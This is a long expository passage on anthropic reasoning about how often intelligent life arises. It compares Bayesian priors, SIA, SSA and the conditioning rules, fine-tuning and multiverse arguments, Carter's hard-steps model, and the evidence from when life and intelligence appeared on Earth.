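The prior 1/(1 − p) rises so steeply near p = 1 that the area under it is infinite, and it gives no probabilities until we limit how close p can come to 1. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping 2020) therefore uses a softer version, proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) starts instead from our ignorance of how many conditions intelligence requires, and spreads probability evenly over ln(1 − ln p). The number of conditions is then roughly as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 20 and 40.

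| Prior for p | Chance that p exceeds 0.9 | The same after applying SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, each log-uniform from 10^-10 to 1 | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| Log-uniform from 10^-20 to 1 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Even over ln(1 − ln p), from 10^-20 to 1 | 3% | 16% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 10% | 19% |
| Proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 20% | 40% |
| Proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), from 10^-10 to 1 − 10^-10 | 45% | 90% |

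In every row, the probability that p exceeds 0.001 is at least 99 percent after applying SIA. Only under the last prior is p likely to be close to 1, and the chance of that was already 45 percent under that prior before applying SIA.

The case for that last prior is weaker than the beaker example makes it seem. Kipping and Lewis derive the prior by treating technological species as a population with births and deaths. If λ is the ratio of the birth rate to the death rate, the share of worlds with such a species at any one time is F = λ/(1 + λ), and a log-uniform prior for λ gives Haldane's prior for F. But F differs from p because it also depends on how long species survive. If intelligence arose on every suitable planet and soon died out, p would be 1 and F would be close to 0.

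Kipping and Lewis also don't think our existence should update the prior at all. Jaynes held that testing one beaker would tell us a good deal about the rest, but he assumed an experimenter who would exist whatever happened in the beaker. Using SIA in effect means treating Earth as a beaker that someone tested from outside.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal reaches nearly the same results as SIA without using a reference class. Under his rule, Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC), you use all your evidence, including memories as minor as the name of your kindergarten teacher. "Non-indexical" means that you count only the fact that someone with exactly those memories exists, not the fact that the memories are yours.

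To show why the details matter, Neal imagines an experiment with 1 to 20 subjects, each number equally likely. The subjects sit in separate rooms and toss a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you count only the fact that some subject got that sequence, 20 subjects are about seven times as likely as one. The ratio is below 20 because someone in a large group is very likely to get the sequence anyway. If you also count your age, your hair colour and your tastes in music and food, hardly any group would include a person who matches. Each extra subject then adds equally to the chance of a match, so 20 subjects are 20 times as likely as one. You get the same answer by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

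The same thing happens with planets. The existence of some observer only sets a floor for p near 1/N, but a person with your exact memories is a different matter. Let ε be the tiny chance that a planet with intelligence produces one. Then:

P(someone has your memories) = 1 − (1 − pε)^N ≈ Npε

This keeps rising in proportion to p, as it does under SIA. Brewer and colleagues consider the result unacceptable. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a jail cell. With log-uniform priors, FNC lets her conclude from her own existence, with 99.9 percent probability, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

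FNC and SIA give different results only if the universe is enormous. Neal estimates that human brains could hold about 10^30,000,000,000 different sets of memories. In a universe large enough to make all of them likely to occur, someone would probably have yours whether p is 0.9 or one in a million, so FNC no longer favours either value. Neal would rather set such universes aside at first, and asks why we should strive for a good outcome here if everything happens somewhere.

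### Adding a selection step

Neal mentioned an alternative, Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), but dismissed it because it seemed to require each person to have a "mystical" essence beyond their memories. Brewer and colleagues argue that it requires no such essence. Under FIC, Alice's evidence is that she exists and that she was selected from all observers. They compare this to a computer program that simulates a universe. If any observers arise, the program picks one at random and prints that observer's memories; otherwise, it prints that there were none.

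Suppose first that Alice knows the total number of observers, M. If each has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like her, the chance that she exists is about εM. Given that she exists, the chance that the program selects her is 1/M. For any M of at least 1, the product is:

εM × 1/M = ε

If M is zero, the product is zero. The size of the population has dropped out, and all that matters is whether there are any observers. Alice doesn't actually know M, so she averages over its possible values, which gives ε times the probability that M is at least 1. With N suitable planets and a chance p of observers on each, the likelihood is:

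P(Alice exists and is selected) = ε × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

ε is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't affect the comparison. That leaves the at-least-one formula, which sets a floor on p near 1/N. For ten billion planets, the likelihood ratio between a p of 0.9 and a p of one in a million is 1, whereas under SIA and FNC it is 900,000.

The algebra is sound, but the result depends on the selection step. The program prints somebody's memories in any universe that has observers, so it resembles the reporter who interviews only lottery winners. FNC fits a different program, which is given a description of Alice in advance and searches the universe for her. Brewer and colleagues justify their version by saying that, before you know the contents of your memories, you know only that they must be one of the sets the universe produces. Supporters of SIA would dispute this starting point because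 it assumes that you are somebody. The doomsday argument also holds under FIC, so Adelstein's device is a problem for FIC as well.

### Does the reference class problem go away?

FIC selects Alice from a class, so anyone using it must decide who belongs in that class. Brewer and colleagues claim that this choice doesn't affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question being asked.

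In one example, Alice was born in Wales and wants to know how the population of Wales compares with that of the United States. If the reference class is everyone in those two countries, the likelihood of her being born in Wales is proportional to the Welsh share of the total. If the class is everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, the denominator is larger and the answer seems to change, but only because the formula is written in terms of population sizes. The Welsh share of the larger total equals the UK share of that total multiplied by the Welsh share of the UK population, and Alice's evidence bears on each of these proportions.

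This works when the proportions that a wider class brings in are unrelated to the question. It fails in the version of God's Coin Toss with the dogs, because including them brings in the human share of all the occupants, which depends on the coin. That share is 100 percent after heads and 1 percent after tails, so the wider class changes the probability of heads from 1/2 to 100/101. An appendix by Brewer and colleagues contains a correction term for this kind of dependence, but the term doesn't determine whether dogs belong in the class.

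The abundance of intelligence raises the same difficulty. Brewer and colleagues use conscious observers as their class and expect other choices to make little difference. Suppose instead that the class is all animals, and we want to estimate how often intelligence arises on planets that already have animals. If those planets all have similar numbers of animals, and intelligent beings are always a small minority, then the intelligent share of the class is proportional to the chance that intelligence arises. The likelihood ratio between a chance of 0.9 and a chance of one in a million is then 900,000, the same as under SIA.

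The class must be large enough, which seems to favour this wider class. To learn what share of Britain is Welsh, Alice needs a class that includes the rest of Britain. Similarly, to learn how often animal life leads to intelligence, she would seem to need a class that includes animals on planets where intelligence didn't evolve. One could exclude animals because they can't reason about their own existence, but Brewer and colleagues say the method works even for rocks and has no necessary connection to consciousness. They leave a formal theory of reference classes to a later paper.

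## The same inference in the fine-tuning debate

Cosmologists ask the same question about the whole universe that astronomers and biologists ask about planets. Bostrom counts about twenty free parameters in the best physical theories, which physicists have to measure because no theory predicts them. If some of these had been slightly different, life as we know it could not have arisen. For example, if the early universe had expanded slightly more slowly, it would have collapsed again before it cooled below 10,000 degrees, and if it had expanded slightly faster, it would have contained only thin hydrogen gas. Physicists call this sensitivity fine-tuning.

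An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four reactions to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may be a lucky coincidence that we have to accept, or it may reflect a gap in current physics that a better theory will close. A designer may have chosen conditions suitable for life. Or there may be many universes with different conditions, in which case life could be inevitable somewhere even if it is very unlikely in any one universe.

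### Weak, strong and final anthropic principles

Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in a 1974 paper to remind readers that observers can expect to observe only what is compatible with the conditions they need. His weak principle concerns our place and time within the universe. At a tenth of its present age, the universe would have contained too little carbon for life like ours, and at ten times its present age, most stars like the Sun will have burnt out. So the age we measure is not a random draw from all the ages the universe will have.

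Carter's strong principle is that the universe itself "must" be of a kind that allows observers to appear at some point. He meant "must" as a deduction from evidence, as in "the lights are on, so she must be at home". The principle can also be read to mean that no universe without the capacity for observers could have existed. Bostrom accepts the first reading as trivially true and asks what reason anyone has to believe the second.

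The philosopher John Leslie also treats Carter's principles as tautologies, but he points out that a tautology can help explain something. If three groups of four lions enter a wood and only eleven lions come out, the fact that three fours make twelve helps explain why you should stay out. Likewise, the anthropic tautology can help explain fine-tuning, but only if many universes with different constants really exist.

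The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler published rival versions in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). Their final principle is that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out.

| Principle | Claim | Does it follow from a selection effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (Carter) | Observers find themselves only where and when observers can exist | Yes |
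| Weak (Barrow and Tipler) | The constants we observe suit carbon-based life | Only if the observers are carbon-based |
| Strong (Carter, as a deduction) | Observers exist, so the universe allows them | Yes |
| Strong (Barrow and Tipler) | The universe must have properties that allow life | Not if "must" means more than a deduction |
| Final (Barrow and Tipler) | Intelligence must arise and will then last for ever | No |

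Barrow and Tipler offer three interpretations of their strong principle: someone designed the universe to produce observers, observers are needed to bring the universe into being, or our universe could not exist without an ensemble of others. A selection effect supports none of these claims about how the world works. Even the strong principle does not make intelligence inevitable, because a universe can allow life without containing any. Only the final principle does, and our existence is poor evidence for its claim that intelligence will never die out, because observers who were going to die out next century would also find today that intelligence had survived so far.

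### A double six and a firing squad

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that people who infer many universes from fine-tuning commit what he called the inverse gambler's fallacy. In his example, a gambler walks into a room as someone throws two dice, sees a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many throws already that night.

Suppose the gambler is deciding whether the dice were thrown once that night or fifty times. The throw he watched had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six on either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1. His mistake is to reason as if he had learned only that a double six came up at some point in the night. That has a probability of 1/36 with one throw and 1 − (35/36)^50, or about 76 percent, with fifty, so it would favour fifty throws by about 27 to 1.

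Bostrom, following three critics who replied to Hacking in 1988, changes the example so that the gambler waits outside and a friend calls him in only after a double six. His chance of entering the room is 1 in 36 if there is one throw and 76 percent if there are fifty, so on entering he can correctly favour fifty throws over one by 27 to 1. This version is closer to our position, since nobody could have observed a lifeless universe. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, likewise treats the procedure that selects a universe for observation as the key issue. He argues that fine-tuning supports many universes once we take that procedure into account.

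Leslie's best-known example seems to show that a selection effect can matter less than this suggests. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, who all fire and all miss. Leslie thinks the prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, and that it would be foolish to say only that he could not have observed anything else.

Suppose a prisoner faces twelve marksmen, each of whom misses by accident one time in ten. The chance that all twelve miss by accident is one in a trillion, but if they have agreed to spare him, he is certain to survive. If he had put the odds at a million to one against such an agreement before they fired, his survival makes them a million to one in favour.

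The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the prisoner learns nothing about the marksmen's intentions from surviving. The prisoner can observe only that he survived, so Sober assumed that he is alive to observe something when calculating the probability of that observation. The probability is then 1 whether the squad meant to spare him or to kill him. Sober rejected the argument from fine-tuning to a designer for the same reason. But a guard watching from the wall could have seen the prisoner die, so the guard should conclude that the squad almost certainly spared him. Even after sharing what they saw, the prisoner and the guard could still disagree by a factor of a trillion.

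Weisberg, in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replies that the firing squad involves no observation selection effect. He attributes Sober's result to a confusion about which information belongs in the background. The prisoner's survival is the evidence, so the prisoner shouldn't also assume it when calculating how probable it was. Weisberg concludes that a selection effect doesn't make fine-tuning uninformative either.

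Weisberg is right about the prisoner, but the extension to the universe is less secure. The prisoner was going to face one particular volley whatever its outcome. His survival is evidence about the marksmen who fired at him, but not about how many other executions took place that day, since none of those could have saved him. The gambler outside the door would have been brought in after any successful throw. He learns that there were probably many throws. If he already knew that there were fifty, he learns little about whether the dice were loaded, because fair dice would have brought him in 76 percent of the time, and dice that always land on double six would have done so with certainty.

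An observer in the prisoner's position can infer that p is high, while one in the gambler's position can infer only that N × p is not tiny. We are not exactly like either, because we did not exist before our planet and our universe produced us. The dispute is therefore the same as the one between SSA and SIA, over whether to treat our existence as something that might not have happened.

### Does our universe give evidence of others?

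White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, defends Hacking's conclusion in a more careful form. The existence of many universes would make it more probable that some universe permits life, but we know more specifically that this one does. If each universe has the same small chance of having the right constants, ours had that chance however many others exist. White gives the analogy of someone who wonders why she feels sick. Hearing only that somebody is sick might give her a little reason to think that Adam got drunk last night, but she has no reason to think so once she knows that she is the one who is sick.

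Bostrom notices that this move also affects the question about planets. If the evidence is that life arose on *this* planet, just as White speaks of *this* universe, it favours a p of 0.9 over a p of one in a million by 900,000 to 1. That is Whitmire's conclusion about the origin of life. White's reading therefore blocks the inference from life to many universes but allows the inference from life to a high p.

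| How to read the evidence | Its probability | Effect of a larger N | Effect of a higher p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life arose somewhere | 1 − (1 − p)^N | Raises it until one success is nearly certain | The same |
| Life arose on this one, identified in advance | p | None | Raises it in proportion |
| Life arose on mine, using SIA | Proportional to N × p | Raises it in proportion | Raises it in proportion |

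Bostrom objects that White's reading treats our universe differently from the others without good reason. Both accept that the existence of some life-permitting universe is evidence for many universes. On White's view, learning that this universe is ours removes that support, so learning that it was a different one would have to strengthen the case for many. But only our presence distinguishes our universe from the rest, and we are in it only because it permits life.

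Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, find a gap in the step from chance to probability. They imagine Roger, who lives in a universe with "Universe One" stamped on the outside, where he can't see it. There may also be a Universe Two. Roger knows the chance that Universe One contains life, but he doesn't know that he lives in Universe One. Giving his own universe a name doesn't help, because he can't tell whether the name refers to Universe One or Universe Two. To work out the probability that *his* universe would contain life, he needs a rule for evidence about his own location.

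They try three such rules on a small model. There is one universe with probability 2/3 and four with probability 1/3. Each universe is a single room in one of four equally likely colours, and you wake up in a black one. In the first version, every room has an occupant. In the second, which represents fine-tuning, each room has a one in ten chance of having one. The table gives the factor by which your evidence favours four universes over one.

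| Rule | Every room occupied | Each room occupied with chance 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1 | 3.4 |
| SIA | 4 | 4 |
| Counting only that someone has your evidence | 2.7 | 3.8 |

The last rule works like Neal's Full Non-indexical Conditioning. In the second version, all three rules raise the probability of four universes from 33 percent to between 63 and 67 percent. Under SIA, however, the odds of four universes rise by a factor of 4 whether or not life needs fine-tuning. Isaacs and colleagues agree with White that SIA's support for many universes isn't really a fine-tuning argument.

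They also prove that the agreement is not a coincidence. Their proof compares one universe with two. To illustrate with the same one-in-ten chance, the probability that exactly one universe is inhabited is 0.1 if there is only one, and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, if there are two. Knowing that exactly one is inhabited would favour two universes by 1.8 to 1. The rest of your evidence couldn't change that ratio, because an extra empty universe changes nothing that anyone can observe. If there is only one universe, it must be inhabited, because you exist, so the comparison already covers that case. If there are two, both might be inhabited, which can only add to the probability of your evidence on that hypothesis. Your evidence therefore favours two over one by at least 1.8 to 1.

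The theorem covers any number of universes below 1/p. A second theorem covers larger numbers, but it also assumes that our evidence would not count against there being many universes if every universe had life. Both theorems assume that the universes are independent and that our evidence doesn't depend on what happens in other universes. Within those limits, they are a strong reply to the claim that fine-tuned life is no evidence for a multiverse. They don't establish how probable a multiverse was to begin with.

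The size of the support for a multiverse is a separate difficulty. Isaacs and colleagues imagine that you read a 410-page book of random-looking letters, and that the only alternative to a single universe is a multiverse of 10^100 universes. If your only evidence is that somebody read that exact book, the probability of the multiverse rises from one in a million to 99.99... percent, with 94 nines in total. SIA gives a similar boost before you open the book. SSA avoids this result but brings back the doomsday argument.

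### An anthropic prediction that worked

In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg used the existence of observers to set an upper limit on the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space. A positive constant speeds up the expansion of the universe, and one that is too large pulls matter apart before galaxies can form. Weinberg calculated that it could be no more than a few hundred times the present density of matter. That range was narrow compared with theoretical estimates. *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* (Huang, 2026) gives a rough theoretical estimate that exceeds the observed value by more than 60 orders of magnitude.

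Many physicists at the time expected an undiscovered principle to make the constant exactly zero, but Weinberg's reasoning suggested that it was not zero. If the constant varies between universes, and all values in the narrow range that allows galaxies are equally likely, few observers should find a value extremely close to zero. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, at a rate that implies a constant about twice the density of matter. That is well below Weinberg's limit, but later calculations by Weinberg and his colleagues suggested that around one observer in ten would see a value that small.

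The upper limit follows from the existence of galaxies, because the constant must be small enough to have let them form. This reasoning needs neither a multiverse nor a theory of observers. Expecting a value above zero requires assuming both that there are many universes and that we are typical observers in them. Huang points out that different ways of weighting universes give drastically different predictions, and that nobody can define the density of intelligent life even in our own universe. Huang weights each universe by how long observers could exist in it, and combines a negative constant with the energy of a hypothetical field of extremely light particles called axions. In that model, there is about a 40 percent chance of finding that matter makes up between 10 and 90 percent of the cosmic energy density, as it does now.

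Weinberg's success does not support the inevitability of intelligence, because he assumed that observers exist and worked out what followed for the constant. His prediction also did not depend on how often observers arise. Changing the fraction of galaxies that produce intelligence from one in a trillion to all of them would multiply the number of observers in each universe by the same factor, which cancels when the universes are compared.

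### Hard steps in a multiverse

Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, uses the same method to test theories about life. Sandora assumes that the more observers there are in universes with given constants, the more likely we are to find ourselves in one of those universes. A theory about what life needs predicts which universes most observers live in. If it predicts that hardly any live in a universe like ours, it is hard to believe both the theory and the multiverse.

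The main test is the strength of gravity. By Sandora's measure, gravity could be up to 134 times stronger before stars burnt out too quickly for life. Stars would be smaller and more numerous in universes with stronger gravity. If every star had the same chance of producing observers, most observers would live in those universes, and the chance of finding gravity as weak as ours would be about 4 in 10 million. If a star's chance of producing observers instead grows in proportion to its lifetime, the longer lifetimes of stars in weak-gravity universes offset their smaller numbers. Every strength up to the limit is then equally likely, but the probability of a value as low as ours is still only 0.7 percent.

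A hard step is a necessary evolutionary step whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. When evolution needs several of them, extra time makes each one more likely, so doubling a star's lifetime more than doubles the chance of completing them all. On the same scaling, this favours universes with weaker gravity than ours and longer-lived stars. Sandora concludes that the hard-steps model is incompatible with the multiverse.

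This result doesn't support inevitability, because several models in which the build-up of oxygen set the pace of evolution fail the same test, and Mills and colleagues propose an oxygen delay in place of hard steps. The result also depends on assuming a multiverse. Someone with good evidence of hard steps could accept Sandora's calculation and reject the multiverse instead, which is how Sandora hopes to make the multiverse testable. Without independent evidence for other universes, we can't use the calculation to infer how hard it was for intelligence to evolve on Earth.

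### Where planets and universes differ

The same selection effect and at-least-one formula apply to both planets and universes. But astronomers have detected thousands of planets around other stars and no other universes.

For planets, then, luck needs no new assumption, because we know of billions of places where intelligence could have failed to arise without anyone noticing. For universes, the value of N is disputed. If ours is the only one, N is 1 and the chance of at least one success is p. Our existence is evidence against values of p far below 1/N, which in this case includes every small value. Even under SSA, if luck had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing constants that permit life, our existence favors any hypothesis that guarantees such constants over luck by a million to one.

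That comparison supports a designer who wanted life, or a large enough multiverse, by the same factor as it supports necessity. A theory that merely fixes the constants gains no support until someone shows that it fixes them at values that permit life. The reason is the one White gave about unknown biases in chemistry, that the laws could as easily have favoured a lifeless result. The figure of one in a million is also invented. Astronomers can hope to measure how many planets have life, but physicists have seen only one set of constants, so they have no sample from which to estimate how often other values occur.

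A proof that the constants had to permit life would also not show how likely intelligence is to evolve on a given planet. Every planet in the galaxy has the same constants, including those where nothing ever evolved. Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence are both hypotheses about a universe with our physics.

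## What the timing of life and intelligence shows

Under SSA, we can't infer from our existence whether intelligence is nearly certain on a planet like Earth or a million-to-one accident. The date of our arrival is separate evidence, because observers have to appear during their planet's habitable lifetime but don't have to appear near its end, as we did. According to *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Earth has had an atmosphere and liquid water for about 4.4 billion years and will support plants and animals for only about another 0.9 billion. Life began early in this habitable period, and a technological species appeared late.

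### Carter's three timescales

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared three lengths of time. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization on Earth. The habitable lifetime, T, was about 10 billion years, assuming Earth would stay habitable until the Sun ran short of hydrogen. The expected time, which nobody can measure, is how long evolution would take on average to produce a civilization if a planet like ours stayed habitable forever.

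The time evolution took to produce intelligent life and the Sun's lifetime differ by a factor of only about two, and Carter thought this needed explaining. The Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak, while evolution is slow because living things are complicated. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* states the same premise, that biological and stellar timescales depend on different processes and so should be uncorrelated. Researchers who think Earth's slowly changing environment set the pace of evolution reject this premise.

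If the premise is right, the expected time could be far shorter or far longer than T. It would be a coincidence if the two were about equal, so Carter set that case aside. If the expected time were far shorter than T, intelligence would have appeared early in Earth's history, which didn't happen. If it is far longer, almost every planet runs out of time before intelligence appears. On the few planets where intelligence does appear within T, it usually takes a large part of that time, so observers there would find that it arose late, roughly as we do. Carter concluded that civilizations like ours are probably extremely rare.

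The strength of this conclusion depends on the prior. Suppose the expected time is equally likely to fall in each of the 14 tenfold ranges between a million and 10^20 years. Our late arrival nearly rules out the three ranges below a billion years, which leaves one between 1 and 10 billion years and ten above that. If our arrival date is about equally likely under each remaining range, the odds are 10 to 1 that the expected time exceeds 10 billion years. If the prior stops at 10^12 years instead, the odds are only 2 to 1.

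### Counting hard steps

Carter estimated that strong selection steadily directed towards humans would have produced us tens of thousands of times faster than evolution did. But selection favours whatever is useful at the moment, so progress towards a distant outcome has to wait for suitable circumstances. Carter modelled this as a series of steps, each with a fixed chance of happening per year. Eyes should be an easy step, because even a crude light detector is useful almost everywhere. Wings seem harder, because rudimentary ones are usually a burden, and Carter knew of no organism that had evolved a freely turning wheel.

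Easy steps finish in time on nearly every planet, so only the hard ones matter. If a step has a small chance λ per year, the chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when the expected wait, 1/λ, is much longer than t. For n hard steps that must happen in order, the chance is:

P(all n steps by time t) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × t^n / n!

It therefore grows as t^n. Doubling the available time doubles the chance of completing one hard step, but multiplies the chance of completing five by 32. Now consider only the planets that finish within T. The rates cancel, and the share of these planets that have finished by time t is (t/T)^n. Their average finishing time is T × n/(n + 1), which leaves:

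expected time left = T/(n + 1)

*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) shows that the gaps between successive hard steps have this same average length. We can therefore estimate n from the time Earth has left.

| Habitable time left (billion years) | T (billion years) | Hard steps that best match it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 10.0 | about 1 |
| 1.8 | 6.2 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | about 5 |

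The top row roughly matches the figures of 1983, when Carter concluded that there had been only one or two hard steps. This surprised him, because the fossil record seems to contain many difficult advances, such as the placenta. He guessed that many of them were unnecessary, and that a civilization could just as well have arisen among egg-laying animals. Later climate research suggested that the brightening Sun would end complex life in about a billion years, and Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight steps. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) cites a newer estimate of 1.8 billion years, which would lower the number to two or three.

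Even one hard step would rule out local inevitability. A hard step is one whose expected wait is longer than T, so fewer than 63 percent of planets complete it in time. With two hard steps, p is below 27 percent, and with five it is below 0.4 percent.

But the time left is weak evidence about the number of hard steps. With 0.9 billion years remaining, our arrival date is only 2.4 times as likely with five hard steps as with one, and 1.3 times as likely as with ten. The evidence against large numbers is stronger, because with 20 hard steps only about 2 percent of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom infer that luck could have helped human evolution past a few bottlenecks but can't have sped it up evenly over billions of years, so ordinary evolution must account for the rest. They also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million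 years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the last has only just happened, the chance that another fell within those 6 million years is about 1 in 200.

These limits assume that evolution never loses a step it has made. Shulman and Bostrom note that if catastrophes sometimes wipe out the organisms that carry an advance, successful planets will tend to be the ones that completed the remaining steps quickly, before another catastrophe. Carter's model would then underestimate the number of hard steps, though they expect the effect to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe.

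### What a successful run hides

We can learn almost nothing about how difficult each hard step was from its date. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials with ten numbers each, so they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open on average. If the person had unlimited time, we could guess which lock was which from how long each took to open.

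Now suppose everyone who tries has one hour to open all five locks, and you hear only about those who succeed. In Hanson's example of a successful run, the times are 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks still stand out, but the other three look alike. Even a lock that takes a million years to open on average would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs.

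This happens because a hard lock is almost equally likely to open in any minute of the hour. Its difficulty determines how many people open it in time, but hardly affects when they open it. The same applies to planets. Two hard steps with expected waits of ten times T give a p of about 1 in 200, while waits of a million times T give about 1 in 2 trillion. Observers in both cases would find the same pattern of dates in their past.

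Hanson's successful run also shows how unreliable an estimate from one leftover period can be. The five times add up to 0.942 hours, so about three and a half minutes remain. Someone who applied the formula T/(n + 1) to this leftover time alone would infer about 16 hard locks.

Hanson also argues in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that the major transitions in Earth's history seem to be spaced roughly evenly, and that the typical gap between them is about as long as the habitable time that remains. He thinks this would be a remarkable coincidence unless there were several hard steps. Carter's 2007 paper lists dates based on work by the palaeontologist J. William Schopf. Life began too early to date, cyanobacteria appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and cells with nuclei appeared between 2.5 and 1.8 billion years ago. Sexual reproduction followed about 1.2 billion years ago, large animals about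 0.6 billion years ago, and civilization only now.

The hard-steps model predicts equal gaps only on average. Because the steps happen at random times, individual gaps should vary by nearly as much as their average length. Carter's list has four steps in the 4.5 billion years between the cyanobacteria and the time Earth becomes uninhabitable, and no gap is shorter than about 0.6 billion years. Four random dates would be that well spaced only about once in 80 tries. The steps are therefore more evenly spaced than the model predicts, perhaps because people who list major transitions tend to pick ones that are far apart. This makes the even spacing poor evidence for hard steps.

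### How far lateness counts against inevitability

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues use the dates of earlier transitions as well as our own late arrival. The transitions that led to us include the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellularity and intelligence. Their simplified Bayesian model starts from uninformative priors, which are meant to favour no particular answer. They find that the expected transition times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, "perhaps by many orders of magnitude".

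A simpler calculation with a single transition shows how much of the result comes from the dates and how much from the prior. Suppose the expected wait is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range from a million years to 10^12 years. The prior probability that it exceeds Earth's 5.3 billion habitable years is 38 percent. Learning that the transition happened after 4.4 billion years raises this to 88 percent. If the prior extends to 10^20 years, the same date raises the probability from 73 to 97 percent. In both cases the odds increase about 13-fold, because a late transition is very unlikely if the expected wait is short. But the date is no more probable if the expected wait is 10^12 years than if it is 10^20. So the dates can suggest that a transition is hard, but the "many orders of magnitude" come from the prior.

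The same one-transition model can test local inevitability. If intelligence has the same chance of arising in every year, then p = 1 − e^(−λT), and each value of p implies a distribution of arrival dates on successful planets. The table compares how well different values of p predict an arrival 4.4 billion years into a 5.3-billion-year period.

| Chance on each planet (p) | Fit to our arrival date, compared with a tiny p | The same multiplied by p, as under SIA |
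|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The middle column applies to anyone who takes our existence as given, as SSA does. Our late arrival then favours a tiny p over 0.99 by 10 to 1 and over 0.999 by 45 to 1, but it hardly distinguishes a p of one in ten from one in a million. SIA again favours larger values, but the best-supported value is about 0.7, not 1. In this model, then, our lateness is evidence against local inevitability under both rules, but extreme rarity remains a serious possibility only under SSA.

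The modest figures in the middle column help explain why *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* finds odds of only 3 to 2 in favour of rare intelligence. Its model has two random events, the origin of life and the later origin of intelligence, and both must happen within T. The odds compare a very slow rate for intelligence with the average over all possible rates, weighted by the prior. Because that average includes slow rates too, these are not the odds of rare against common intelligence. The likelihood of the data approaches zero for rates so fast that intelligence would usually follow life almost at once.

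All these calculations assume that intelligence, like radioactive decay, has the same chance of occurring in the next year however much time has already passed. A long series of moderately slow steps would take a more predictable amount of time. For example, a hundred steps that each took 44 million years on average would take 4.4 billion years in total, usually within half a billion years either way. About 97 percent of planets would finish within 5.3 billion years, so intelligence would be close to inevitable and would still arrive late. Carter objects that the expected time would then fall just short of T by coincidence. That is a reason to give such a process a low prior probability, but our arrival date fits it very well.

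Timing can also fail to reveal obstacles. *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps* distinguishes "try-try" steps, in which a planet gets repeated chances at a constant rate, from the "try-once" steps mentioned earlier. If a planet gets a single one-in-a-million chance at the start, it succeeds immediately or never, so the planets that succeed show no delay. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar problem in the evolution of brains. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but the first design to appear takes over every niche and can almost never develop into a human-level mind. Most planets would then reach a dead end, while the history of the lucky ones would look unremarkable. Ruling out hard steps would therefore not show that p is close to 1.

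### Life's early start

Life appeared on Earth so soon after the oceans formed that many scientists have concluded it starts easily. The selection effect complicates this inference. If evolution needs billions of years to get from microbes to intelligent observers, those observers will find themselves only on planets where life began early, even if an early start is rare.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, measured how much evidence remains. They assumed that life has a constant chance λ of starting in each unit of time once a planet is ready for it. Let a be the time from then until the earliest evidence of life, and let b be the latest that life could have started and still have produced observers by now. The probability that life appeared as early as it did, given that it appeared early enough for us,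 is:

(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

When λ is large, this is close to 1. When λ is very small, it is close to a/b, because a single rare event is equally likely to happen at any time in the available period. The data can therefore favour easy life over hard life by at most about b/a. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, a is 0.2 billion years and b is 3 billion, so the ratio is 15. With more conservative values of 0.8 and 0.9 billion, the ratio is only 1.1.

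With so little evidence, the prior largely determines the answer. A prior uniform in λ gives most of its probability to high rates, and Spiegel and Turner found that it implies life arises easily, whatever the date of the earliest fossils. They found that an influential earlier argument that life is common, by Lineweaver and Davis, implicitly relied on such a prior. A prior uniform in the expected wait, 1/λ, implies just as strongly that life rarely arises. They preferred a log-uniform prior, under which the data affect the answer. In the optimistic case, with the lowest rate set at one per thousand billion years, this prior leaves a 12 percent probability that λ is below one per billion years. Allowing lower rates raises that probability. Finding life with an independent origin, on Mars for instance, would be much stronger evidence, because our existence didn't require it.

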